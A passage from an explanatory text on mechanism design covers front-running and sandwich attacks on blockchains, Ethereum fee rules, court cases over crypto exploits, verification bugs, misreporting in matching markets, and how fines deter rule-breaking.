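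Suppose Anna wants to buy tokens from an exchange that is itself a smart contract. The contract holds 10,000 dollars and 10,000 tokens, and it sets prices by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. If Anna pays in 1,000 dollars, she should receive

$$10{,}000-\frac{10{,}000\times 10{,}000}{11{,}000}\approx 909\text{ tokens}$$

A trading program, or bot, sees her order in the mempool. It pays for a place just before her and another just after, which traders call a sandwich attack:

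| Step | Dollars in the contract | Tokens in the contract | What the trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| Bot spends 1,000 dollars | 11,000 | 9,091 | 909 tokens |
| Anna spends 1,000 dollars | 12,000 | 8,333 | 758 tokens |
| Bot sells its 909 tokens | 10,820 | 9,242 | 1,180 dollars |

The bot makes 180 dollars, less fees, and Anna gets a sixth fewer tokens than she would have without it. She can protect herself by setting a minimum number of tokens she will accept. If she sets it at 900, the bot can spend only about 53 dollars ahead of her and makes about 11 dollars. But a strict minimum also makes her order fail when ordinary trading pushes the price up too far.

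Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, documented bots that bid up their fees against one another to get the best places in a block. They named the profit from ordering transactions "miner extractable value", now usually called maximal extractable value, or MEV. They also warned that it could threaten the record of past transactions. If a miner earns 2 for adding a new block but could earn 50 by replacing the last block with a version in which he makes the profitable trades, he has a reason to replace it.

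The exchange contract priced all three trades in the table correctly. Anna lost money because the producer, or a bot that paid him, saw her order and acted on it first. An auctioneer can do something similar by opening the envelopes before inventing a bid.

### Ethereum's fee rule

Users also have to decide what to pay for a place in a block. Until August 2021, Ethereum used a first-price auction, so they had to guess what others would offer. The rule that replaced it, known as EIP-1559, sets a base fee that everyone in the block must pay. Roughgarden (2020), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, analysed the proposal before Ethereum adopted it. Blocks vary in size, up to twice a target. If $b$ is the current base fee, $g$ the size of the current block and $g^*$ the target, the next base fee is

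$$b'=b\left(1+\frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{g-g^*}{g^*}\right)$$

If the base fee is 100, a full block raises it to 112.5 and an empty block lowers it to 87.5. Users can add a tip for the producer, but Ethereum destroys, or "burns", the base fee.

Burning the base fee prevents private refunds. Suppose the base fee is 100 and Ben would pay at most 60. If the producer kept the fee, he could include Ben's transaction and secretly return 50. Ben would gain 10 and the producer 50. When the fee is burned, including the transaction costs the two of them 100 whatever they agree. That is more than the 60 Ben would pay, so they have no profit to share.

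Roughgarden (2021) proved three properties of the rule in a second paper, *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*. A producer who looks only at the current block does best by filling it as intended. No private agreement between the producer and users can leave them better off as a group. And users do best by bidding honestly, except when demand suddenly spikes. Normally everyone willing to pay the base fee fits into the block, so the fee works like a price tag. In a spike, the block can't hold everyone willing to pay, so users compete through tips as they did in the old auction.

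Roughgarden also described a "tipless" alternative that sets a fixed tip. Users then have no reason to misstate their bids, even when demand spikes, but those whose transactions are left out of the block have a reason to pay its producer privately.

*Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) examines what happens without the strong assumption that block producers consider only the current block. A miner who leaves a block empty gives up its tips but lowers the next base fee, for example from 100 to 87.5. Users who would have paid 100 can then offer part of the difference as tips, so the miner profits if he produces enough of the following blocks. The proposal's designers had recognised this danger from a miner with more than half the computing power. The 2023 analysis found that the strategy can be profitable for smaller miners too, and that others may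 then benefit from joining in without any agreement.

### Why no fee rule can do everything

Roughgarden's two designs fail in different ways during a spike, and Chung and Shi (2021) proved in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* that some such failure is unavoidable. When block space is limited, a rule can make honest bidding best for users and also prevent profitable deals between the producer and a single user only if it never includes any transactions.

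Goldberg and Hartline's argument about Anna and Ben also applies to the producer. His income can't depend on a user's bid, because he and the user could then profit together from a false one. Since he would earn nothing from a user who bid zero, he must earn nothing from any user.

Suppose a block has room for one transaction, and Anna and Ben each value the place at 10. The price is 6, and Anna gets the place. Ben would gain 4 from having it, so he offers the producer 1 to include him instead of Anna. The producer accepts, because he officially earns nothing from either of them. At a price of 10, Ben would have no gain to share with the producer, but the rule can set that price only by using the users' bids, which gives them a reason to bid less.

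Chung and Shi avoided the result by counting a cost that it leaves out. A fake or inflated bid that misses this block may get into a later one, and whoever submitted it then has to pay. Some rules meet this weaker standard, but they generally have to use randomness.

Block producers who trade on their own account cause a further problem. Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design with Active Block Producers*, proved that if producers may have such interests, no rule under which users ever pay for a place in a block can be incentive-compatible for both users and producers. EIP-1559 and the tipless design therefore both lose their guarantees.

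Suppose Anna's transaction is worth 20 to her after the base fee, but it would buy a bargain that the producer could take himself for a profit of 5. He will include her transaction only if she tips more than 5. Her best tip is therefore slightly above 5, but she doesn't know his profit. For bidding her true value to be her best strategy, the rule would have to charge her the lowest bid that would have got her transaction included. It can't, because that bid depends on a profit only the producer knows.

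In a paper the following year, the same three researchers got round this by having bots bid for the chance to profit from each transaction. The bids reveal what each transaction is worth to the bots. The mechanism is incentive-compatible for users, bots and producers, but it guarantees only about half the total value that an ideal selection would achieve.

Some newer blockchain designs have several producers contribute to each block, so that no single producer controls its contents. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for Leaderless Blockchain Protocols* (2025) shows that the designer must then also model a game between the producers, who have to divide the fees. The paper proposes that users pay what they bid and producers share the revenue equally. Following the rule is then an equilibrium for the producers, and none of them would do better in any other equilibrium. But users are back in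 a first-price auction, where they have to guess how much to bid.

### Is it fraud to use what the code permits?

The DAO's attacker never had to defend his argument in court, but two later cases tested it. Mango Markets was a lending and trading platform that ran as a smart contract. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg raised the price of the platform's token, MNGO, by trading with himself, then used his holdings as collateral to borrow about $110 million.

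A simplified version shows how a trader can profit by trading with himself. Suppose he uses one account to sell contracts on 400 million tokens to his other account at 4 cents per token. One account will gain whatever the other loses. He then buys tokens on several small exchanges until the price reaches 54 cents. The code correctly calculates a $200 million profit for the buying account from the price he controls, and the platform accepts that profit as collateral for a loan. He withdraws the loan and abandons both accounts.

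Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". He later returned $67 million under a settlement with the platform's members, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025.

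The judge threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that Eisenberg had lied to anyone. Mango Markets had no terms of service and required no promise to repay. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" the judge wrote, as DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports. The platform had measured the collateral itself, so Eisenberg had not misstated its value.

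In an appeal filing of 22 December 2025, prosecutors argue that borrowing means intending to repay, and that the platform's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also dispute that the software was running on its own, since people could change or pause it and did so in response to Eisenberg. Such control is common. DL News also reports that another blockchain, Gnosis Chain, changed its software to recover $9 million lost in a hack of the exchange Balancer.

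The second case concerned the market for blocks. Most Ethereum validators leave the assembly of blocks to specialist builders, who compile profitable ones, including the bots' sandwich trades, and bid to have a validator publish them. Software called MEV-Boost connects builders and validators through intermediaries called relays. A validator who read a block before committing to it could take its profitable trades for himself, so the relay hides the contents until the validator has signed.

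The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno ran an Ethereum validator. In April 2023, they placed eight bait transactions that looked like large purchases, timed for their validator's turn. Bots prepared to sandwich them. The brothers then signed a commitment with two of its fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* describes how the relay failed to check those fields and released the block's contents, while the network rejected the block. This gave the brothers time to publish another block. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens, so the bots bought at inflated prices and could not sell. The bots' owners lost about $25 million in 12 seconds.

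Ethereum did prohibit part of this, since a validator may not sign two blocks for the same turn. According to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026), the penalty was about 1 ether, which was then worth less than $2,000. The rule was not enforceable in Myerson's sense, because breaking it earned more than ten thousand times the penalty. Ethereum's designers had scaled the penalty to the number of validators who offend together because they were worried about attacks on the whole record, not about one validator stealing from a few bots.

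At the brothers' trial, the prosecution argued that they had lied to obtain money, while the defence argued that they had outsmarted other traders in a risky market. The jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. One juror said that "finding the appropriate standard was a struggle", according to IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*. The brothers then asked Clarke to acquit them, and DL News reports that they relied on the Eisenberg ruling at a hearing in 2026.

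The judge granted the acquittal on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person deceived, and she found none. Someone who places a transaction in the public pool makes no promise to bots that hope to exploit it. The zeros in the signature were false, but the relay never checked them, so they didn't affect what it did. Protos' *Code is Law* reports that she called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal that follows a hung jury, whereas in Eisenberg's case a higher court could restore the jury's verdict.

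The point about the relay is the least comfortable part of the ruling, because it means that a program that checks less is legally harder to defraud. A human clerk who handed over secret papers without reading a forged signature might get more sympathy than the relay did.

Neither judge held that whatever code permits is lawful. Clarke ruled only on the charges and evidence before her, and said that the brothers might have frustrated the purpose of MEV-Boost. In Eisenberg's case, WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged whether his trades on other exchanges were lawful by their effect on the wider market, not by Mango Markets' design. Both judges also gave weight to the absence of terms of use. A platform that made its users promise not to manipulate prices might therefore get more help from the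 courts, but it would be relying on the law, which its software had seemed to make unnecessary.

Engineers can also fix the specific flaw the brothers used. In 2025, Ethereum's developers chose to build the exchange between validators and builders into the blockchain's rules, in an upgrade called Glamsterdam, so that the two sides would no longer have to rely on a relay. The change would not stop sandwich attacks, because builders could still include them.

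### What happens when the code is proved correct?

The DAO's error was an ordinary programming mistake of the kind that formal verification can rule out. In formal verification, programmers specify precisely what a program should do and prove that the code does it, with a computer checking every step of the proof. A specification for The DAO could have required that no member ever withdraw more than her share.

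In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers, as a blockchain does. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong answers.

Most of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects a verified program to the disk and the network. The proof for Verdi, for instance, assumed that saved data would survive a crash, but the code that saved the data could lose it if the server crashed while updating a stored copy. Other bugs were in the specifications, so the programs provably did something their designers had not intended, and a few were in the tools that checked the proofs.

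A theft in May 2025 from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, involved a similar boundary. Cetus was written in Move, a language designed to prevent common errors in smart contracts. Move stops a program when ordinary addition or multiplication gives a number too large to store, but not when the program multiplies by shifting digits to the left. Any digits that no longer fit are then lost. On a six-digit counter, shifting 1,001 three places to the left gives 001000 instead of 1,001,000. Cetus had a separate check for this, but its limit was wrong, so an attacker could obtain an enormous share of a fund for a single token, and took about $220 million. Sui's validators froze roughly $160 million of it and later voted to return it, much as Ethereum's miners had reversed the theft from The DAO.

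These cases are weaker evidence against verification than they may seem. Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols that the three proofs covered, although such errors are common even in mature unverified systems. They also used what they knew of the proofs' assumptions to decide where to look for bugs, and built a testing tool aimed at the boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

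An earlier test of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, gave the same result on a larger scale. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tried translated some valid programs wrongly. In about six years of processor time on CompCert, a compiler whose core has been proved correct, they found such errors only in the parts without a proof, while the other compilers had many in their cores.

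Verification could have protected The DAO in the same way, because its error was in the contract. It would not have protected Mango Markets unless somebody had specified what should happen when a borrower controls the price. A proof about an exchange's pricing formula also doesn't stop a bot from trading ahead of Anna.

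## Why do people misreport when honesty is provably their best strategy?

A mechanism can fail because participants don't recognise their best strategy, even when the software is correct, the operator is honest and nobody is bribed. The evidence is clearest in systems that match applicants to jobs, schools and university courses. Many of them use deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962.

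### How deferred acceptance works

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla are new doctors, and three hospitals, City, Lake and Hill, have one post each. The doctors rank the hospitals and the hospitals rank the doctors:

| Doctor | Ranking | Hospital | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | City, Lake, Hill | City | Carla, Ben, Anna |
| Ben | City, Lake, Hill | Lake | Anna, Carla, Ben |
| Carla | Lake, City, Hill | Hill | Anna, Ben, Carla |

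A doctor without a post applies to the highest hospital on her list that has not yet rejected her. The hospital provisionally keeps the best applicant it has had so far and rejects any other. This continues until every doctor has a post or has run out of hospitals.

| Step | Application | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna to City | City keeps Anna |
| 2 | Ben to City | City keeps Ben and rejects Anna |
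| 3 | Carla to Lake | Lake keeps Carla |
| 4 | Anna to Lake | Lake keeps Anna and rejects Carla |
| 5 | Carla to City | City keeps Carla and rejects Ben |
| 6 | Ben to Lake | Lake keeps Anna and rejects Ben |
| 7 | Ben to Hill | Hill keeps Ben |

The result is stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their current match. Ben would rather work at City or Lake, but each prefers the doctor it got to him.

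Anna might worry that she would lose the post at Lake by applying to City first. She would if hospitals made final decisions in each round, as they do in the Boston mechanism. City would take Ben and Lake would take Carla in the first round, leaving Anna with Hill, so she would do better to put Lake first. Under deferred acceptance, Carla's post at Lake is only provisional, so Anna loses nothing by applying to City first.

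*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) gives a short argument that honesty is best for any applicant. In a trial run without Anna, the hospitals apply to the doctors, and City gets Ben, Lake gets Carla and Hill gets nobody. Anna's menu is the set of hospitals that prefer her to whatever they got in the trial, namely Lake and Hill. Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that deferred acceptance always gives her the hospital on her menu that she ranked highest. Her list can't change the menu, so she does best by ranking honestly.

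Under deferred acceptance, honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for the side that applies. The National Resident Matching Program, which places American medical graduates in their first jobs, once used a version in which hospitals applied to students. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024), the program mistakenly told students that honesty was their best strategy. Students apply in the current version. Special rules for couples slightly weaken the guarantee, but simulations suggest that only about one applicant in 10,000 could gain by misreporting.

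The guarantee that honesty is the best strategy also requires that applicants can rank every option at no cost, as *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) points out. If each doctor could list only two hospitals, Ben's honest list of City and Lake would leave him without a job.

### Applicants who ranked the scholarship lower

Economists usually can't check whether a ranking is honest, because they don't know what the applicant wants. Israel's system for postgraduate psychology courses is an exception. Since 2014 it has used a form of deferred acceptance in which applicants rank a place with a scholarship separately from the same place without one. An applicant might prefer course A with a scholarship, then course B, then course A without a scholarship. But hardly anyone should prefer course A without the scholarship to course A with it, because the scholarships were prestigious and had no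 conditions. The universities never saw the applicants' lists.

Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, examined 704 applicants' ranked lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place on a course that also offered scholarships. In 137 of them (19.5 per cent), the applicant left out the scholarship place or ranked it below the unfunded one. Some applicants may have left it out to save effort, but that would not explain why 73 of the 652 lists that included both versions of a course (11.2 per cent) ranked the unfunded one higher. The master's scholarships were worth between about $2,000 and $23,000 a year.

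Every email and letter from the system included advice to rank honestly, applicants could submit lists of any length, and a pop-up message appeared if they ranked only one version of a course. The true rate of misreporting may be higher, because this check can't detect someone who puts her second-favourite course first.

In *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2017) found that at least 10 per cent of Hungarian university applicants made a similar mistake in 2013, giving up a free chance of a tuition waiver worth thousands of dollars.

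In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) tested 1,714 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings for the real match. Each student ranked five imaginary hospitals for a simulated match, which the instructions said would use the same procedure as the real one. Students received a gift card worth $50, $25, $15, $10 or $7.50, depending on the hospital they matched with, or $5 if they didn't match. To earn the most, students should have ranked all five hospitals from highest to lowest card value, but 399 of them (23.3 per cent) did not. About two-thirds of those 399 ranked all five in the wrong order, and most of the rest left some out.

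The students may have been careless, because a $50 gift card matters much less than a career. But those who admitted misreporting in the real match also misreported more often in the experiment, at 33.0 per cent compared with 22.6 per cent. In an earlier survey by Rees-Jones, 17 per cent of 579 students said their real list did not reflect their true preferences, although only 5 per cent gave strategic reasons. Surveys probably understate misreporting. Of 53 Israeli respondents whose lists showed they had misreported, only 29 admitted it.

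Earlier laboratory experiments found misreporting rates of 20 to 30 per cent, and *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines misreporting by language models.

### What misreporting costs

Many misreports turn out to be harmless. Hassidim and colleagues recalculated the Israeli matches for 130 applicants who had misreported, counting each person once. If these applicants had ranked the scholarship place just above the unfunded one, 3 would have won a scholarship, and if they had ranked it first, 10 would have. Most of the others had no chance of a scholarship, though they couldn't be sure of that when they applied.

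In the American experiment, students who misreported earned an average of $18.20, while those who reported truthfully earned $22.80. Misreporting doesn't account for the whole difference, because students with low test scores both earned less and misreported more. Rees-Jones and Skowronek had assigned these scores at random, and they affected how the hospitals ranked each student.

One person's misreport can also change what others get. If Ben had left City off his list, he would still have got Hill, but Anna would have got City and Carla would have got Lake. In Hungary, costly mistakes moved tuition waivers from richer students to poorer ones. That may be welcome, but school districts often choose these mechanisms so that families who are good at strategy have no advantage. In the American experiment, men benefited from the confusion because women were eight percentage points more likely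 to misreport.

### Mistake, distrust or fear of disappointment?

Many applicants seem to think they can improve their chances by ranking a realistic option higher, which would be true under the Boston mechanism. The most common reasons Israeli applicants gave for misreporting were that they had little chance of a scholarship or wanted to improve their odds of admission. American students misreported less if they did better on a reasoning test. Those who had received advice from the matching programme's website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank honestly, although students who consult it may be more careful in general.

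Distrust of the operator explains little of the misreporting in the American case, because 97.3 per cent of the students trusted the programme to run the match honestly. Only three Israeli respondents blamed misunderstanding or distrust of the system. Distrust may matter more in school choice. A 2015 report from the Center on Reinventing Public Education found that parents in Denver and New Orleans had heard the advice to rank honestly, but few believed it.

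A more serious rival to misunderstanding is that people dislike being disappointed. Suppose a scholarship is worth 100 to Anna and she has a 10 per cent chance of getting it. Ranking it first is worth 10 to her on average. But if ranking it first raises her hopes, and missing it then costs her 15 in disappointment, she loses

$$0.9\times 15=13.5$$

on average and is better off not trying. With a 50 per cent chance she would gain 50 and lose only 7.5. Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, model applicants who misreport deliberately in this way. The honesty theorem then fails to apply to them, because it assumes that they care only about where they end up.

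This could explain why weak applicants misreport more. In one laboratory experiment, the same person was about three times as likely to misreport when she expected the lowest priority as when she expected the highest, according to a later draft by Hassidim and colleagues. But a person who thinks she can improve poor odds by aiming lower would show the same pattern. Rees-Jones and Skowronek tried to separate the two explanations by asking a random half of their students where they expected to end up before they ranked the hospitals. Asking made no difference, but this may be because a small gift card did not raise the students' hopes much.

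Some people also leave out options they consider hopeless. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) cites evidence that Chilean university applicants do so even when their lists have room. This does them no harm if they are right about their chances. But hopelessness doesn't explain why someone would list both versions of a course and rank the one with a scholarship second, so misunderstanding remains the most convincing explanation for those cases.

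### Making honesty obvious

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard than strategy-proofness. Take the honest strategy and any alternative, and find the first point at which they require different actions. Honesty is obviously best if, from that point on,

$$\text{worst result of honesty}\;\ge\;\text{best result of deviating}$$

whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if this holds for every participant and every deviation.

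A second-price auction fails the test that the worst result of honesty be at least as good as the best result of misreporting. Suppose Anna values a painting at 100 and compares a bid of 100 with a bid of 110. The worst result of bidding 100 is that she loses and gains nothing. The best result of bidding 110 is that nobody else wants the painting and she gets it for almost nothing. To see that 100 is still the better bid, she has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid, as the proof that honesty is her best strategy does.

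In an ascending auction, Anna can see that she should stay in until the price reaches her value of 100, without considering what the others might bid. If she quits at 60, she gets nothing, and staying in until 100 can't leave her worse off than that. At 101, quitting still gets her nothing, while staying in can't make her better off and could lose her money.

In a 1987 laboratory experiment, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin compared ascending auctions with second-price auctions. The price matched the second-highest value, as theory predicts, in 76 per cent of the ascending auctions but in at most 20 per cent of the second-price auctions, and 30 rounds of practice did not eliminate the difference.

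Li tested three pairs of mechanisms. The two in each pair should produce the same results, but only one is obviously strategy-proof. In one pair, four people shared out four prizes of different value. When they took turns to choose, which is the obviously strategy-proof version, everyone made the best choice in 93 per cent of games, but when they submitted rankings and a computer chose for each of them in turn, the outcome matched honest play in only 64 per cent. People also played better under the obviously strategy-proof version in the other two pairs, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

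Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch tested Li's explanation in *Obviousness around the clock* (2022) by repeating Li's comparison of auctions and adding three intermediate versions. These separated the effects of watching a price clock, bidding live on it, and seeing how many rivals remained. Li's theory attributes the improvement to live bidding, but they found no significant effect from it. Nearly all the difference came from the feedback that bidders received, which should not matter in theory. Auctioneers still have good reason to use a rising price, even if Li's explanation is wrong.

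### What the stricter standard rules out

If the object must go to the bidder who values it most and only the winner pays, an ascending auction is the only obviously strategy-proof format. Li also proved that top trading cycles, a procedure in which people swap places they have a claim to, can't be made obviously strategy-proof with three or more participants.

Applicant-proposing deferred acceptance is strategyproof for applicants, but it isn't obviously strategyproof, a stricter standard that requires the worst outcome from honesty to be at least as good as the best outcome from misreporting. Depending on what the others submit, a student who ranks schools honestly might get her third choice, while ranking her second choice first might get her that school. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed that asking applicants one question at a time doesn't solve the problem in general. A designer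 who wants stable matches therefore has to rely on applicants to understand that, for any given set of lists from the others, an honest list does at least as well as any other list they could submit.

Like the incentive auction, the stricter standard also guarantees that no group can deviate in a way that benefits every member. If a group could, some result of deviating would be better for the first member to deviate than some result of honesty, which the definition rules out. The guarantee again leaves out side payments. Li notes that his model has no moves after the mechanism ends, so participants can't pay or punish each other afterwards.

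A game can meet Li's standard and still be hard to play. A chess player in a winning position has an obviously best strategy by Li's definition, because the strategy's worst result is a win, but finding it may take more foresight than most players have.

### Describing the mechanism differently

A designer who needs deferred acceptance can still change how she explains it. Applicants usually learn the steps of the procedure, but it takes a technical proof to show from them that honesty is best. Gonczarowski and colleagues instead describe the procedure with a menu, which makes the reason clear. The other participants determine which posts you can have, and you get whichever of those you ranked highest.

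The menu doesn't tell applicants who gets the other posts, since the matches in the trial run may differ from the final ones. For top trading cycles, a small change in the order of the steps produces one description that shows both the menu and everyone's match. Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that no comparable change works for deferred acceptance. To show one applicant her menu and also work out everyone's match, a description that goes down the applicants' lists has to keep track of far more than a single provisional matching.

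*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which many people learned to work out the results of deferred acceptance without realising that honesty was their best strategy. An explanation based on menus conveyed this better, but on average it had only a small effect on how people ranked their options.

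## Can better theory or better engineering close the gap?

A clearer description may persuade an applicant to rank honestly, but it won't stop a gambler from heating a temperature sensor. Designers can close implementation gaps more broadly by writing rules that depend on fewer assumptions, making cheating unprofitable, or continuing to test and revise a mechanism after it starts running.

### Rules that depend on less knowledge

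A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In 1987 Robert Wilson, later one of the FCC's auction advisers, complained that game theorists assumed too much common knowledge. Bidders may all know an auction's rules, but theorists also assume they all know how likely each possible value is. "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality," Wilson wrote. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) takes this passage as its starting point.

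An example shows what can go wrong. Anna and Ben each value a painting at 60 or 90, with equal chances, and their values match 80 per cent of the time. In a second-price auction, Anna gains only when she values the painting at 90 and Ben values it at 60. If her value is 90, she therefore expects to gain $0.2\times 30=6$. A seller who knows the 80 per cent figure can take this gain by adding a charge that depends on Ben's bid. Anna pays 8 if Ben bids 90 and receives 2 if he bids 60, so on average she pays

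$$0.8\times 8-0.2\times 2=6\quad\text{if her value is 90,}\qquad 0.2\times 8-0.8\times 2=0\quad\text{if it is 60.}$$

Anna still does best by bidding honestly, because her bid doesn't affect the charge. If Ben faces the same charge based on Anna's bid, the seller earns 78 on average instead of 72, which is as much as a seller who knew both values could get.

But suppose the values actually match 90 per cent of the time. When Anna's value is 90, she then expects to gain 3 in the auction and pay a charge of 7, so she does better to stay away. If the values match only 60 per cent of the time, she expects to lose 2 when her value is 60. A plain second-price auction earns the seller 6 less when her figure for how often the values match is right, but she can run it without any such figure, and an honest bidder never loses by taking part.

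In the late 1970s, Roger Myerson used a computer to work through three small auction examples. In the two where the buyers' values were correlated, the seller earned as much as if she had known those values. In the third, where the values were independent, she earned less. Myerson built his theory on the independent case. Brooks and Du (2025), who recount this in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, argue that he chose well, because auctions tailored to one pattern of correlation don't carry over to others.

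A simpler rule may perform nearly as well as a more complex one. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2013), in *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design*, compared a simple double auction with another way to run a market where equal numbers of buyers and sellers each trade one item. With two traders on each side, the auction's operator ranks the four bids and asks and sets the price at the third lowest. If the sellers ask 40 and 60 and the buyers bid 70 and 90, the price is 70 and everyone trades. A seller's ask never sets the price she receives, so she asks honestly. The buyer who bid 70 set his own price, and could have paid 61 by bidding 61. Buyers therefore bid slightly low, and some worthwhile trades don't happen.

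The other mechanism prevents this with charges like Anna's, calculated from what traders believe about one another. In simulations with normally distributed values, the simple auction lost 7.9 per cent of the possible gains with two traders on each side, but only 0.26 per cent with eight. Switching would recover that 0.26 per cent. But on average half the buyers do not trade, and each of them would lose nearly 20 times as much as the whole market gained. The operator might also need a large subsidy.

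In the simple auction, the operator doesn't need to know the distribution, but the buyers still do, because they use it to work out how far below their values to bid.

### What robust mechanisms still assume

Bergemann and Morris aim to state the hidden common-knowledge assumptions and then relax them. In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), they asked when a rule can work whatever participants believe about one another. In many settings, this is possible only if honesty would still be best for each participant even after learning everyone else's information, provided the others report honestly. With private values, this condition is the same as strategy-proofness. When payments have to add up to a fixed total, a rule can sometimes work under all beliefs without meeting the condition.

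Relaxing the assumptions can also overturn familiar results. Hanming Fang and Morris modeled bidders who each have a rough idea of the rival's value, and found that first-price and second-price auctions no longer raise the same revenue on average and that neither format always raises more.

Brooks and Du survey a more cautious method, which judges a mechanism by its worst result across everything participants might know and every equilibrium they might play. They acknowledge that this can be too cautious. The method ranks a mechanism that always earns 1 above one that earns nothing in a single case, however far-fetched, and 2 in every other. Its usual form also requires the designer to know how likely each underlying value is, and participants to start from the same probabilities. The operator may have to randomise exactly as promised.

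An equilibrium can be bad even when everybody's information is as the designer assumed, as in the painting auction where Ben bids 150 while Anna and Carla bid zero. Brooks and Du mention the remedy of adding a secret random reserve price with a small probability. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a reserve drawn uniformly between 0 and 200. Ben now risks paying up to 150 for a painting he values at 80, so he does better to bid 80, and the original bids are no longer an equilibrium.

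But he gains only about 0.12 on average by lowering his bid, while the arrangement with Anna and Carla is worth almost 80 to him. If he sees any real chance that Anna will then outbid him, he will keep bidding 150. The remedy therefore depends on bidders responding to tiny incentives and trusting the seller to draw the reserve before she opens the bids.

The operator's promise matters even more in Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, which studies a decision-maker who may not follow her own plan. In one of its examples, an auditor scores banks from 0 to 100. She wants to give high scores to sound banks and low scores to weak ones, but every bank wants a high score. A bank's satisfaction is the square root of its score, so it dislikes risk. If 40 per cent of banks are sound, the auditor's best plan is to give a bank that claims to be sound a one-in-three chance of 100 and otherwise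 zero, and to give a bank that admits to being weak about 11. The bank's average satisfaction is the same either way:

$$\tfrac13\sqrt{100}=\sqrt{11.1}\approx 3.33$$

A bank therefore has no reason to lie. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the auditor will drop the plan and use her own judgement. If banks were honest, she would then give 100 to those that claimed to be sound and zero to the rest. Even this small chance gives every bank a reason to claim to be sound, so the auditor learns nothing. Iakovlev proves that under any fixed plan, as the chance that she drops it shrinks towards zero, the limit of her payoff is no higher than what she could get by listening to the banks without a plan.

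Full commitment isn't safe either, because it can leave banks indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so they may answer at random. Iakovlev's solution is for the auditor to commit only partly, to a plan that slightly favours the answer she would punish if she used her own judgement. The banks are then indifferent only if their answers are informative. In an insurance example, this secures a payoff about 10 per cent higher than with no communication, compared with 30 per cent for the best result under full commitment. The guarantee does not cover the equilibrium in which everyone gives the same answer, which no plan of this kind can eliminate.

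These results allow for differences in what participants know, but not in what they can do. A second-price auction works whatever the bidders believe, but Anna can still defeat it if she can arrange for Ben's envelope to get lost.

### How large must a fine be?

A designer who can't prevent an illegal action can try to make it unprofitable. Suppose a trader gains $G$ by breaking a rule. With probability $p$, the authorities catch her, take back the gain and fine her $F$. On average she makes $(1-p)G-pF$, so the fine deters her if

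$$pF>(1-p)G$$

With a gain of $1 million and a 5 per cent chance of detection, the fine must exceed $0.95/0.05=19$ times the gain, or $19 million.

If the trader keeps the gain, the condition becomes $pF>G$. The fine in this example then has to exceed $20 million, which is only slightly more than if she loses the gain. The difference matters much more when detection is certain, because any fine is then enough if she loses the gain, but it must exceed the full $1 million if she keeps it. Ethereum made the mistake of having rules that penalised the Peraire-Bueno brothers but did nothing to recover the $25 million.

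The probability $p$ must include the chance that somebody acts on the evidence. The Dutch government knew about Telfort's letter to Versatel and didn't investigate. JPMorgan returned $125 million and paid a $285 million penalty for its electricity bids. If the $125 million was its whole gain, a company that foresaw those terms would have obeyed the rules only if it thought the chance of punishment was above $125/410$, or about 30 per cent.

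A fine can't exceed what the offender is able to pay. If the trader in the example owns only $4 million apart from her gain, the condition requires

$$p>\frac{G}{G+F}=\frac{1}{1+4}=20\%$$

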